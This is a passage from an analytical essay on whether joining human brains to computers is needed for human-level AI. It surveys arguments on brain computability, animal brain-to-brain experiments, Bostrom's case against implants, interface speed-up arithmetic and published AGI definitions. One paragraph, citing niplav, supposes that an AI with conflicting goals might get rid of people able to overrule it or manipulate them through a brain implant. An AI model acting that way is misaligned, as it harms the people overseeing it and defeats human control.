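*The Relativistic Brain* proposes a more specific candidate for the missing property. According to a review by Pacífico and Dantas (2023), Nicolelis and Cicurel regard the brain as a hybrid of digital and analogue. The analogue part consists of the electromagnetic fields that neural tissue generates, and they hold that neither how these fields arise nor what they do can be computed. Danaylov (2015) reports in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* that they made 23 predictions that experimenters could use to falsify their theory. Nicolelis repeated the main claim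 in the title of a 2018 book chapter, *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated by any turing machine*.

If experiments showed that the brain's electromagnetic fields strongly affect thinking, neuroscience would have to change. But engineers routinely simulate electromagnetic fields on digital computers, for example when they design antennas. The theory is right only if a computer could not approximate the effects of the brain's fields well enough, and that is much harder to demonstrate than that the fields affect thinking.

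Cooper (2009), in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, takes seriously the possibility of hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can. He sees the brain as an obvious place to look for it, partly because the brain forms representations of its own representations in ways that are hard to model. He also quotes the logician Martin Davis, who objected that a usable device for computing an uncomputable function would require a revolutionary new theory of physics, and that nobody could verify the theory because physical measurements are limited.

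Davis makes the strong point that some computable function will always fit experimental data, because experimenters can take only finitely many readings, each to a finite number of digits. *Turing is among us* adds that a Turing machine could, in theory, approximate every mechanical form of computing invented so far to any desired accuracy. The brain might still do something that a Turing machine cannot approximate, but the burden of proof is on those who expect this.

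### How much an analogue signal can hold

Many of these arguments rest on the intuition that analogue signals are richer than digital ones. A voltage can take any value between zero and one, and writing down its exact value might take infinitely many digits. If neurons used all those digits, no digital machine could match them.

Noise prevents this. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest information rate that a noisy analogue channel can achieve:

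C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the range of frequencies the channel carries), and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. For a bandwidth of 1 kHz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the capacity is 1,000 × log₂(101), or about 6,700 bits per second.

An engineer can completely capture a signal with a bandwidth of 1 kHz by sampling it 2,000 times a second. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, each sample holds about 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten voltage levels. Raising the ratio to 10,000 only doubles the capacity, to about 13,300 bits per second. The capacity would be infinite only if there were no noise, and the random motion of molecules in the brain creates noise.

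The formula assumes a particular kind of random noise, and it measures how much information a signal can carry, not what the brain does with it. But a machine doesn't need to reproduce a particular brain's noise to be intelligent. A defender of analogue brains could point out that in a chaotic system, differences too small to measure can grow until they change what the whole system does, so a digital copy of someone's brain would soon diverge from the original. However, the original brain would also have behaved differently if a few of its molecules had moved differently, and its owner would be no less intelligent.

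Processing a finite amount of information may still take a lot of computation. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes the complex processing inside one neuron. Its branches filter incoming signals according to where and when they arrive, and some respond to one input but not to two at once. Researchers needed an artificial neural network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. When they removed the effect of one kind of receptor, a single hidden layer was enough. They were imitating a detailed computer model of a neuron rather than a living one, so the result is better evidence of how much computation copying a brain would take than of whether copying would succeed. But nobody has shown that a machine must copy neurons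 to do what people do.

### Complex systems and new uses for things

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a computer can only do what somebody can express in a mathematical model. They hold that no mathematics can adequately model complex systems like the human mind, whose parts and interactions keep changing and whose behaviour depends heavily on context. In their view, machine learning does not solve this problem, because it needs training data that is representative of future cases, and a system that keeps changing doesn't supply it. Conversation is one of their main examples, because either speaker can change the subject, the purpose or the sense of a word at any moment.

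Landgrebe and Smith's argument is most convincing for prediction. Nobody has a model that can forecast what two friends will say over dinner. But a machine can take part in the conversation without forecasting it, as long as it says something suitable when its turn comes. People manage this too, after learning from a limited and unrepresentative sample of past conversations. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that people have an evolved capacity for coping with novelty that machines lack. That may be so, but the question would then have to be settled by testing how machines cope with novelty rather than by mathematics.

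*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes a related argument about living things. It starts from affordances, the things an object allows an agent to do. A dictionary can be used to check spelling, but also to prop open a door, press flowers or raise a child to the height of the table. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, and no rule derives the next use from the earlier ones. An organism notices new uses because it has needs of its own, beginning with staying alive. An algorithm has only the goals and categories that somebody gave it, so the paper concludes that it cannot find truly new affordances or achieve general intelligence.

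This is a good description of a program with a fixed list of objects and uses. It fits a system trained on a vast amount of text less well, because such a system has no list of uses. Its outputs come from a fixed set, all the texts it could write, but that set includes descriptions of uses nobody has thought of. Everything a person does also comes from a fixed set of muscle movements.

The point about needs is stronger. A machine with nothing at stake may never have goals that are really its own. But people could provide the goals, as Licklider proposed, and they could do so by typing. This version of the claim therefore gives some support to keeping a person in the loop, but not to giving that person a brain implant.

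### Whether machines could learn to be human-like

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human thinking may be a form of computation but argue that nobody could create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer who works under ideal conditions and uses examples of situations paired with what people did in them. The engineer wants a program that behaves in a human-like way somewhat more often than chance. They prove that any practical method for finding such programs would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The time needed to solve an intractable problem grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer would finish.

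Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof assumes, without justification, that the pairs of situations and behaviour in the data could follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour follows a particular, highly structured pattern. Similarly, computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every large timetabling problem, but schools still produce timetables because the problems they face are not the hardest possible ones.

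Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof. They would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for each learning system's tendency to favour some patterns over others, which may make it good at exactly the patterns people produce. His reply shows only that the theorem leaves open whether training will produce human-level AI. Even a repaired proof would be little help to supporters of analogue hardware, because the difficulty it describes comes from learning from examples, and an analogue machine would presumably face it too.

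### The advantage of exact copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came to think that the difference between brains and digital computers may favour the computers. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), his earlier paper, had explored analogue hardware that would learn to exploit its own physical quirks. Such hardware could use very little power, but no two devices would have the same quirks, so nobody could copy what one had learned into another, and its knowledge would be lost when it broke. Hinton called this "mortal computation", and brains work in much the same way.

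A digital network's knowledge is stored in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers that any other machine of the right type can use. In talks and interviews from 2023 onwards, Hinton explained that this lets copies of a network share what they learn. If a thousand copies each read a thousand different books and then pool the changes to their connection strengths, every copy has learned from a million books. People cannot do this, because a teacher's connection strengths would be useless in a pupil's brain. The teacher has to explain things in words and hope that the pupil's brain changes in a suitable way.

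Hinton's argument shows that a physical difference between brains and digital machines can favor the machines, a possibility that writers looking for the brain's special property seldom consider. It doesn't prove that digital machines can match everything brains do.

The brain's clearest advantage is that it uses little energy. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* puts its consumption at roughly 20 watts, and estimates that even today's most energy-efficient brain-inspired chips would need kilowatts or megawatts if scaled up to the complexity of the cortex. Running such hardware would be expensive, but people may choose to pay for it.

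### Linking brains to one another

If some property of living brains were essential to intelligence, a computer made of brains should show it. Nicolelis has come closest to building such a computer, which he calls an "organic computer".

In 2013 his team linked pairs of rats. Duke Health's *Brain-to-brain interface allows transmission of tactile and motor information between rats* describes how one rat, the encoder, saw a light that showed which of two levers to press. When it pressed the right one, a computer turned a sample of its brain activity into electrical pulses and delivered them to the brain of a second rat, the decoder, which had the same levers but no light. The decoder chose correctly up to about 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In a second task the encoder felt with its whiskers whether an opening was narrow or wide, and the decoder was right about 65 per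 cent of the time. The link worked even with the encoder in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

The encoder lost part of its reward when the decoder made a mistake. Nicolelis reported that after such mistakes the encoder decided faster and its brain signal became cleaner. *A brain-to-brain interface for real-time sharing of sensorimotor information* (2013), the paper on the experiment, describes the two animals as forming a complex system.

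Other neuroscientists criticized the experiment in Cossins's *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Rats*. They said the team had combined two existing techniques, decoding brain activity and using it to drive stimulation, without adequate controls, and they called talk of organic computing far-fetched. Science News also found researchers who thought the experiment had a "gee-whiz quality" but taught them little.

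In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) went on to connect as many as four rats in what they called a Brainet. They sent one of two patterns of pulses into the touch area of each rat's cortex. Software then identified the pattern from the rats' combined activity correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for single rats. In another test, they passed a pattern from one rat to a second, then to a third, and back to the first. The pattern survived all four steps 35 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when one rat did every step and about 6 per cent by chance.

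Three rats also forecast rain. One received a stimulation pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received a pattern for rising or falling air pressure. If the software read these as rising temperature and falling pressure, it sent all three rats the pattern for "rain more likely". Otherwise, it sent the pattern for "rain less likely". The whole sequence, including the final reading, was correct 41 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in sessions without stimulation.

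The researchers wrote the rule linking temperature and pressure to rain, and the computer applied it. The rats only had to respond differently to two patterns, and the software had to read three such responses correctly in a row. At the 74 per cent accuracy of the simpler task, that would happen about 41 per cent of the time (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74), which seems enough to explain the forecasting result. A few lines of code would apply the same rule without mistakes.

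Pais-Vieira and colleagues acknowledged that all their tasks used Boolean logic, the true-or-false logic of digital circuits, and they expected Brainets to do better on problems that animals face in nature. They attributed the advantage over single rats to redundancy and shared attention. Combining several noisy readings usually gives a better answer than relying on one, whether the readings come from rats or from instruments such as thermometers.

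The monkey experiments are more interesting as examples of teamwork. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), three monkeys in separate rooms used their brain activity to steer one virtual arm through three-dimensional space. Each monkey saw and controlled only two of the three dimensions, so two monkeys controlled each dimension. Over eleven sessions their success rate rose from 20 to 78 per cent. The researchers attributed the improvement to better coordination, since all the monkeys were already well trained at controlling a device alone. When two monkeys shared control of an arm on a flat screen, the gap between their reaction times shrank from about 200 milliseconds to 10.

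None of these experiments compared the animals with a digital machine working alone, so they cannot show that brains contribute something that machines lack. The links were also digital. Pais-Vieira and colleagues converted the rats' signals into numbers 40,000 times a second before software decoded them. If brains do have a property that no digital system can represent, these links could not have carried it from one rat to another, though they might have carried its effects.

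A person with an implant would likewise keep the special property, and the computer would receive numbers, much as it does from a keyboard. Nicolelis's claim about brains therefore gives people a reason to keep working with machines, but no particular reason to get implants.

Nicolelis doesn't campaign for a Musk-style merger of humans and AI either. Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* reports that he expects people to increasingly assimilate machines. But he also told Miles that heavy computer use is making people think more like computers. The Nicolelis Lab presents his book with Cicurel as an answer to "pseudo-scientific predictions" that machines will soon replace people. The lab also calls the belief that digital machines can emulate all human behaviour a threat to human culture and freedom.

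### Hardware that is neither digital nor a person

Even if digital machines lacked something essential, engineers could try other kinds of hardware before concluding that they needed a person. Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons work. Their processing units stay idle until a signal arrives, and they keep memory and computation in the same place, whereas an ordinary computer constantly moves data between the two. Many, including Intel's Loihi, are still digital, but Patel and colleagues also describe analogue ones built from memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor can store the strength of a connection and apply it to a signal at the same time, without a clock to divide its work into steps. If human-like intelligence depended on continuous signals, this kind of analogue hardware would provide them.

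Memristors are still unreliable, and nobody has built a human-level machine from them. But they might work, so anyone who argues that coupling is necessary because only a person can supply the property digital hardware lacks has to explain why no analogue chip ever could.

The property may belong only to living cells, but researchers can grow those without a person too. *Emerging brain organoids*, a review, traces the idea of using cultured brain cells for simple learning tasks back more than twenty years, and cites an experiment in which cells from a rat's cortex learned to give an expected response to stimulation. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that human and mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play a crude version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells and read their activity to move the paddle. The cells received predictable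 stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and their rallies grew longer.

Other groups use organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* uses them to read Braille. Such tissue has real synapses, changes with experience and uses very little energy, but it needs a constant supply of nutrients, and researchers cannot yet give it the organisation of a brain. Patel and colleagues judge that neuromorphic chips are currently more robust and easier to scale. Some of them work for Cortical Labs, so they have no obvious motive to understate what living neurons can do.

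A supporter of coupling could answer that a dish of neurons is not an organism, since it has no body to look after and no evolved way of life. By the standards of Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, it may be no better off than a chip. But a rat is an organism, and a rat joined to a computer does not have human-level intelligence. The rat lacks, among other things, a human brain, a language and many years among other people. If human-level intelligence requires all of these, only a human being can have it, and the argument no longer depends on whether the hardware is digital. Its supporters would have to show that some mental work requires having lived a human life, and that a machine trained on what people have written about their lives cannot do it.

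## The case that coupling is a detour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees no reason to think people can't build intelligent machines, but he is much more doubtful about implants. In *Paths to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered five possible routes to an intellect far above human level: AI, copying a brain into a computer, improving people biologically, BCIs, and better networks and organisations. He judged BCIs an unlikely route. His reasons also matter for human-level AI, because he argued that an implant good enough to transform someone's thinking would already have to contain human-level AI.

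### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with the risks of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can shift, cause infections or bleeding, and impair thinking. He describes a video in which a patient with Parkinson's disease sits slumped and unable to move until an implant's current comes on, then gets up, walks across the room and performs a pirouette. The implant only sends a current into one small region of the brain, yet in one study, patients with such implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone who cannot walk may well accept these drawbacks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.

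This is the part of his case that engineers are most likely to overcome. For example, if Merge Labs ever manages to put its device outside the head, the danger of bleeding in the brain will mostly disappear.

Surgery aside, Bostrom also thinks enhancement is far harder than therapy, because therapy usually replaces one missing part of a system that otherwise works. A deaf person with an artificial cochlea already has a brain that can make sense of sound. An enhancement has to give a healthy person something extra that they couldn't get more easily another way. People can already get most of what they want from a brain implant, including internet access, by using a computer with their eyes and hands.

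The eyes also take in data very quickly. Bostrom puts the capacity of the human retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex, a large region of the brain, specialises in extracting meaning from what the retina sends. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, or 200 bits per second at eight bits per character. The retina could carry about 50,000 times as much. Readers are slow mainly because they have to understand the words, and someone can read all of a difficult proof three times without following it.

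The retina figure alone doesn't settle the matter, because much of what the eye sends concerns edges, colours and movement, and nobody can use that capacity to read 50,000 books at once. Readers also spend some of their time moving their eyes and recognising letters. An implant that delivered words directly to the brain's language areas might save that time, but it would not help with the proof.

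Bostrom therefore argued that sending data into the brain faster would do little for thinking or learning unless someone also upgraded the parts that make sense of the data. Those parts include almost all of the brain, so the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which he regards as another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one would not need to implant it, because the computer would work just as well outside the skull.

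The last step is convincing for a device that does nearly everything the brain does, but less so for one that improves only a single faculty, such as memory. To rule out the second kind, Bostrom also has to claim that improving one part of the brain achieves little while the rest stays the same. That may be true of understanding a proof, but it is less obviously true for someone who understands proofs easily and forgets them within a week.

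### Rebuilding a brain or building a mind

Vinge thought amplification was an easier route than AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, took the opposite view. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared upgrading a brain to turning a live bird into a Boeing 747. The engineer would have to enlarge the bird in stages, each useful in itself, until it was as big and fast as the aeroplane, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. He thought building a 747 would be easier, though still hard. The engineer would also still have to learn aerodynamics, because nobody can enlarge a wing successfully without knowing how wings work.

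He also pointed to a limit on how people improve themselves. They study and practise, and each discovery can make the next one easier, but nobody has yet rewritten the brain that makes them, and it is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI might be able to rewrite its own program, then use its greater ability to rewrite it again. Yudkowsky thought such a machine's intelligence might increase extremely fast.

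The bird is a deliberately extreme example, and it fits implants that change how someone thinks much better than it fits external computers. A person using a chatbot is more like a passenger in the 747. The comparison also exaggerates how much engineers need to understand before they build, since they can train a neural network without a blueprint of intelligence. On balance, though, this supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because Vinge preferred amplification mainly for the reason that it could work without an explanation of human intelligence, and AI developers have found that they can do without a good deal of that explanation too.

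### How much time a faster link would save

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a better interface could speed up a piece of work. Suppose the interface affects a share *s* of the time the work takes, and makes that share *k* times as fast. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers use the same formula, which they call Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

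An architect who works a ten-hour day might spend two of those hours typing, drawing and reading from a screen. An interface that was 100 times faster would cut the two hours to 72 seconds. But the other eight hours would remain, so she would finish the day's work only about 1.25 times as fast. Making the interface another thousand times faster would save her only about a minute more.

With Licklider's figure of 85 per cent, the result looks very different.

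| Share of the work affected | Gain if that share is 2 times as fast | Gain if 10 times as fast | Gain if 100 times as fast | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.74 | 4.26 | 6.31 | 6.67 |

Which row applies depends on how people spend their time. For a paralysed man writing an email letter by letter, nearly all the delay may come from the interface. But the architect spends most of her day deciding what the building should be like.

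Licklider's 85 per cent was time spent getting ready to think, and a computer can do most of that work for someone who has only a keyboard. A 100-hour job, for example, would have 85 hours of preparation and 15 of thought. If a modern AI system cut the preparation to five hours of typing requests and reading results, the job would take 20 hours, a fivefold improvement without surgery. Even an instantaneous link could then save only those five hours, making the job a third faster. That possible saving shrinks as AI gets better at preparation.

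The formula assumes that people would keep doing the same work in the same way, which isn't always true. People with phones look up facts they would never have crossed the room to check on a computer, although the search is no faster. If consulting an AI took no more effort than remembering a name, people might do it hundreds of times a day and attempt things they now avoid. This is probably the best reason for a healthy person to want a closer link, although an earpiece or a pair of glasses could provide much of that convenience.

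### When the person becomes the slow part

Supporters of merging usually want more than convenience. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging would make AI safe and found none. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI safety, but seeing the problem doesn't require any. Most proposals for merging amount to proposals for faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's plans, examine its neural network and correct its behaviour. An implant might let them do these things faster, but if none of them makes a dangerous AI safe, speed won't help much.

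niplav also argues that faster interaction improves a person's position only by a constant factor. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, they lose the advantage as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. Musk could answer that interfaces will keep improving as well. They may, but the architect's day shows why this would soon stop helping: once the link takes almost no time, the only way to speed her up further is to make her think faster.

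While the AI is the weaker partner, its failings hold the pair back, and better software makes the pair more capable. Once the AI is stronger at most of what a task requires, the person holds the pair back instead, partly because humans take time to think. niplav adds that the AI's ideas may become increasingly alien, so that someone has to translate them into human concepts before the person can judge them.

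Suppose an AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project and a person does the other ten. If engineers make the AI's part almost instantaneous, the project takes about ten hours, and the AI is idle for nearly all of them. An interface that doubled the person's speed would cut the total to about five hours, but removing the person would cut it to almost nothing. A company that kept people in the loop could lose its customers to one that did not.

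The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion about the long run. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he wrote that if people are to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems, they will probably have to dispense with their "biological core entirely". They could do this by replacing the brain part by part, or by scanning it into a computer and enhancing the result. Either way, they would no longer have a brain coupled to a machine.

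These arguments concern speed and capacity, but slow human judgement can still be useful. If ten hours of it made a bridge less likely to collapse, most people would wait. Experiments on human-AI teams could measure how often a person's judgement still improves the work of a stronger AI. People may also want to keep a say in decisions that their input doesn't improve, much as a country might keep jury trials even if judges alone were quicker.

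Being able to overrule an AI may put a person in danger. niplav points out that an AI with conflicting goals would have a reason to get rid of anyone able to interfere with it, and that an implant able to write to the brain might give it a direct way to manipulate them. A device that only reads from the brain would avoid this direct manipulation, but it could not give the person the shared mind that Musk describes. Merging may therefore help only if people can already trust the AI, which is what merging was supposed to achieve.

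### Getting more out of the brain

Bostrom's figure for the retina measures information entering the brain. Supporters of coupling can accept it and reply that the problem is output. Musk, for example, complains about having to type on a phone with two thumbs.

Bostrom also discussed using implants for output. In 2014, patients who could not move or speak were using them to write a few words a minute. He imagined a later version that would connect to Broca's area, a brain region involved in producing language, and pick up inner speech. He thought this would do roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software already do for a healthy person, but with added pain, expense and risk. A device outside the body is also easier to replace when a better one comes out.

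The technology has improved a good deal since then, as the man with ALS who communicates at 56 words a minute shows. But that is slower than ordinary speech, so Bostrom's comparison with the microphone still holds. To appeal to someone who can talk, an implant would have to convey more than words do. It might send the bouquet of flowers as the person pictures it, or a half-formed idea that they cannot put into a sentence.

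Bostrom doubted that this was feasible before human-level AI, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, shaped by experience, genes and chance. The group of nerve cells that helps one person think of a bicycle would not mean "bicycle" in someone else's head. People get round this by putting their thoughts into words, whose meanings they share. An interface that bypassed language would have to find the pattern in one brain that meant the same as a pattern in another, in real time and across perhaps billions of cells. Bostrom said this problem was probably "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without being able to build human-level AI. He thought anyone who understood the brain that well could use the knowledge to build an AI that worked on the same principles.

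Brains differ, but engineers may not need to understand them in detail, because a decoder can learn to map brain activity to output from examples. Speech decoders, which fall far short of human-level AI, learn this way from patients' attempts at sentences that researchers chose in advance.

However, the method relies on knowing the right answer during training. Researchers can know it for a sentence and, with more difficulty, for a picture they have shown someone. If the person has never expressed an idea, researchers have nothing to compare the decoder's guess with. An interface for images therefore seems possible with much less than human-level AI, while an interface for wordless thought may be as hard as Bostrom supposed.

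### An exocortex built in stages

A more ambitious reply is that the brain and the device could learn to interpret each other's signals, so nobody has to solve the translation problem in advance. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes an exocortex that would gradually grow into a person's mind, though it acknowledges leaving out many details of how to build one.

Their proposal starts from the idea that most of the cortex uses variations of one general method for processing information. In experiments on young animals, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part began to represent sights. Adults can adapt too. People who wear a tongue display that turns camera images into patterns of touch feel only a tickle at first, but gradually begin to see with it. If the cortex can learn to use almost any regular signal,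 it might learn to use signals from an artificial extension of itself.

Sotala and Valpola also explained what would make the device part of the mind and not just another source of information. On the account of attention they favour, areas of the cortex compete over how to interpret their inputs, and each influences the others. If someone sees a dim shape in a garden and hears a bark, the sound helps the visual areas identify the shape as a dog. An exocortex with enough connections could join this process, so that it and the brain influenced each other's interpretations. Each would have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant, which would take at least days, and more probably months or years.

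The device could be useful before it replaced the whole brain. Two people with exocortices might send each other tastes, images or complicated ideas through a standard connection that each had to learn only once. An economist linked to a physicist might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. As a brain aged, the exocortex could take over more of its functions, until the person was what Sotala and Valpola call a "partial upload", with many functions still in the biological brain. The brain and device together could then do things that neither could do alone.

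This fills in the middle ground that Bostrom's argument leaves out, between a fast data link and a whole artificial brain. He did consider that the brain might adapt to an implant, but asked why one shouldn't send the same signals to the eyes or ears and let the brain adapt to those. The tongue display tends to support him, since it works without surgery. Sotala and Valpola partly answer this, because a signal to the eye enters at one point, whereas an exocortex would connect with many areas and influence how they interpret everything else. But a chatbot following the economist's work could also suggest the link with physics on an ordinary screen.

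The number of connections is a serious obstacle. The bundle joining the two halves of the brain has 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola guessed that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections. The man with ALS has 256 electrodes. Even a million electrodes would be almost 4,000 times as many, and they would have to write to the brain as well as read from it.

Timing is also a problem, because an exocortex has to process information in much the same way as the cortex, and engineers who could build one would be close to building human-level AI. They might still be unable to build it, since a mind also depends on regions outside the cortex. While those regions remained too hard to copy, a person could supply them, and a person with a partial exocortex would be ahead of any machine on its own. Nobody knows whether that period would last decades or months. If it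 lasted months, it would end while most people were still learning to use their exocortices.

### From treatment to enhancement

Supporters of coupling expect implants to move gradually from therapy to enhancement, whereas Bostrom's contrast between the two suggests a single large step. They think companies will develop implants for patients, who have good reasons to accept the risks, and will make the devices safer and more capable in the process. Some treatments are already close to enhancement. A drug that helps a person with an attention disorder to concentrate may also appeal to a student without one, and an implant for attention or memory might spread in the same way.

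Bostrom himself described an implant that could enhance memory as well as restore it. Researchers placed a dozen or two electrodes in one part of a rat's hippocampus, which is important for memory, and connected them through a chip to a similar number of cells in another part. The chip learned to recognise two patterns, one for remembering the left lever and one for the right, and to pass on the matching signal. When the researchers blocked the natural connection, the implant restored the rat's memory. When they left the connection intact, the implant sent a particularly clear version of the signal, and the rat did better than it normally could.

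He called this impressive but asked how far it would scale. Two memories are very few, and the number of possible patterns grows enormously as engineers add cells. Signals in this part of the hippocampus also run mainly in one direction, while much of the cortex has loops that would be harder to decipher. The implant may have had less obvious drawbacks for the rat, such as making it harder to unlearn the lever when the rules changed. A person could also get the same help without an implant, by writing down which lever to press.

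The comparison with a piece of paper is a problem for the gradual route in general. A patient who cannot speak gains from every increase in an implant's speed, so demand for better implants stays steady until they match ordinary speech. Beyond that point the patient, like everyone else, would compare the implant with a microphone, and each further improvement would have to be worth an operation. Demand may therefore weaken where treatment ends and enhancement begins. Memory could be an exception, because even people with excellent notes forget things when they need them and don't think to look them up.

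## Whether a person joined to a machine counts as artificial intelligence

Suppose engineers made a memory implant good enough to attract healthy people, and an accountant who had one never forgot a tax rule again. She and the implant could do all the mental work she did before, and some of it better. But human-level AI has to work without human help, and this pair includes a human. Whether that should rule the pair out depends on the purpose of defining human-level AI.

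### Human help in published definitions

Surveys that ask AI researchers for forecasts have the plainest wording. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025, though the survey is much older), asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) made their definition more demanding. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it asked researchers to imagine that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

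The 2017 paper aimed to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI". Its comparison with human workers suggests why the machines have to be unaided. If a machine needed an employee's help, its costs would include her wages and its output would be partly hers, so nobody could tell how the machine compared with her. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers that used the same definition. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. Both forecasts are for machines alone, not for people with implants.

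OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "highly" allows for some supervision, but a system that depends on a person at every step would not qualify. The charter also commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, which gives it reason to care most about systems that can act without anyone's help. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

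*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its bottom level, "No AI", includes calculators as a narrow system and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as a general one.

The first principle Morris and colleagues propose is to judge systems by what they can do and ignore how they do it. By that principle alone, Mechanical Turk would rank very high, because its workers can do almost any task on a screen. To keep it at the bottom of their ranking, Morris and colleagues must also require that the ability belong to the machine.

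But they don't require the machine to work alone. They list six levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything to an AI acting by itself, and treat the choice among them as separate from how capable the AI is. They wanted designers to be free to give a very capable AI a limited role where that was safer. An AGI that only answers when someone consults it is still an AGI, as long as its abilities don't come from that person.

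*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This central definition does not mention help. The paper divides human ability into ten equally weighted areas and examines AI systems with tests that psychologists developed for people. The accountant would presumably pass, as she would have before her operation, and only the words "an AI" in the definition exclude her.

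The tests should exclude human help because they are meant to reveal a machine's own weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls the results for the 2024 and 2025 systems "jagged" because the systems had broad knowledge but serious weaknesses elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. If each system had been tested with a person attached, the person would have remembered things for it, and the tests would have missed that weakness.

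Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue for testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they propose testing people under the same conditions with the same tools. But if a company quietly made a person one of the built-in parts, testing the whole system would credit the AI with that person's intelligence.

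In *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a second-level AGI can fully replace people in real tasks, but people still have to create it. People are no longer needed for development only at the third level, which may be unattainable. The other definitions concern what the finished machine can do. People could therefore use brain implants to help them design a machine, and it would still count as human-level AI if it then worked without them.

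"Unaided" is better read as allowing the machine whatever help a competent person in the same job would have, including answers to its questions. A human accountant, for example, asks her client which of two receipts is right. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as one of the abilities an AGI needs.

The amount of human help also varies widely in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, uses a scale that runs from AI handling a task alone to AI that cannot function without continuous human involvement. The middle of the scale is an equal partnership that does better than either partner alone. The AI in such a partnership might be at human level or far below it, because outperforming each partner alone only requires both to add something.

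### The triviality problem

Any system that includes a functioning person is already at human level, even with the machine switched off. The reader in the *SRG 4* discussion was right that people fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, but people also do this for tools that have no intelligence, such as pencils.

The claim is informative about technology only if it means that the pair is more capable than people or that the artificial part is itself at human level. The second meaning makes the coupling irrelevant, because researchers would have to test the artificial part by itself.

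The first meaning depends on which people the pair has to outperform. If the accountant with an AI only has to beat the accountant without one, a spreadsheet may be enough. If she has to beat the best accountants in the world, the claim is much more interesting. If she has to beat accountants who use the same AI, as Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal tools would suggest, the AI gives her no advantage, and any difference in performance comes from her.

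Nobody is at human level by every definition. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires competence in most human professions, which no single person has. Suppose an AI let the accountant also work as a lawyer, a pharmacist and a translator, each as well as a typical member of the profession. She and the AI would then have a range that no individual has ever had, and it would be unfair to call that trivial. But the pair would be exceeding people, and it would still be unclear how much of the legal and pharmaceutical work she was doing herself.

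### The extended mind

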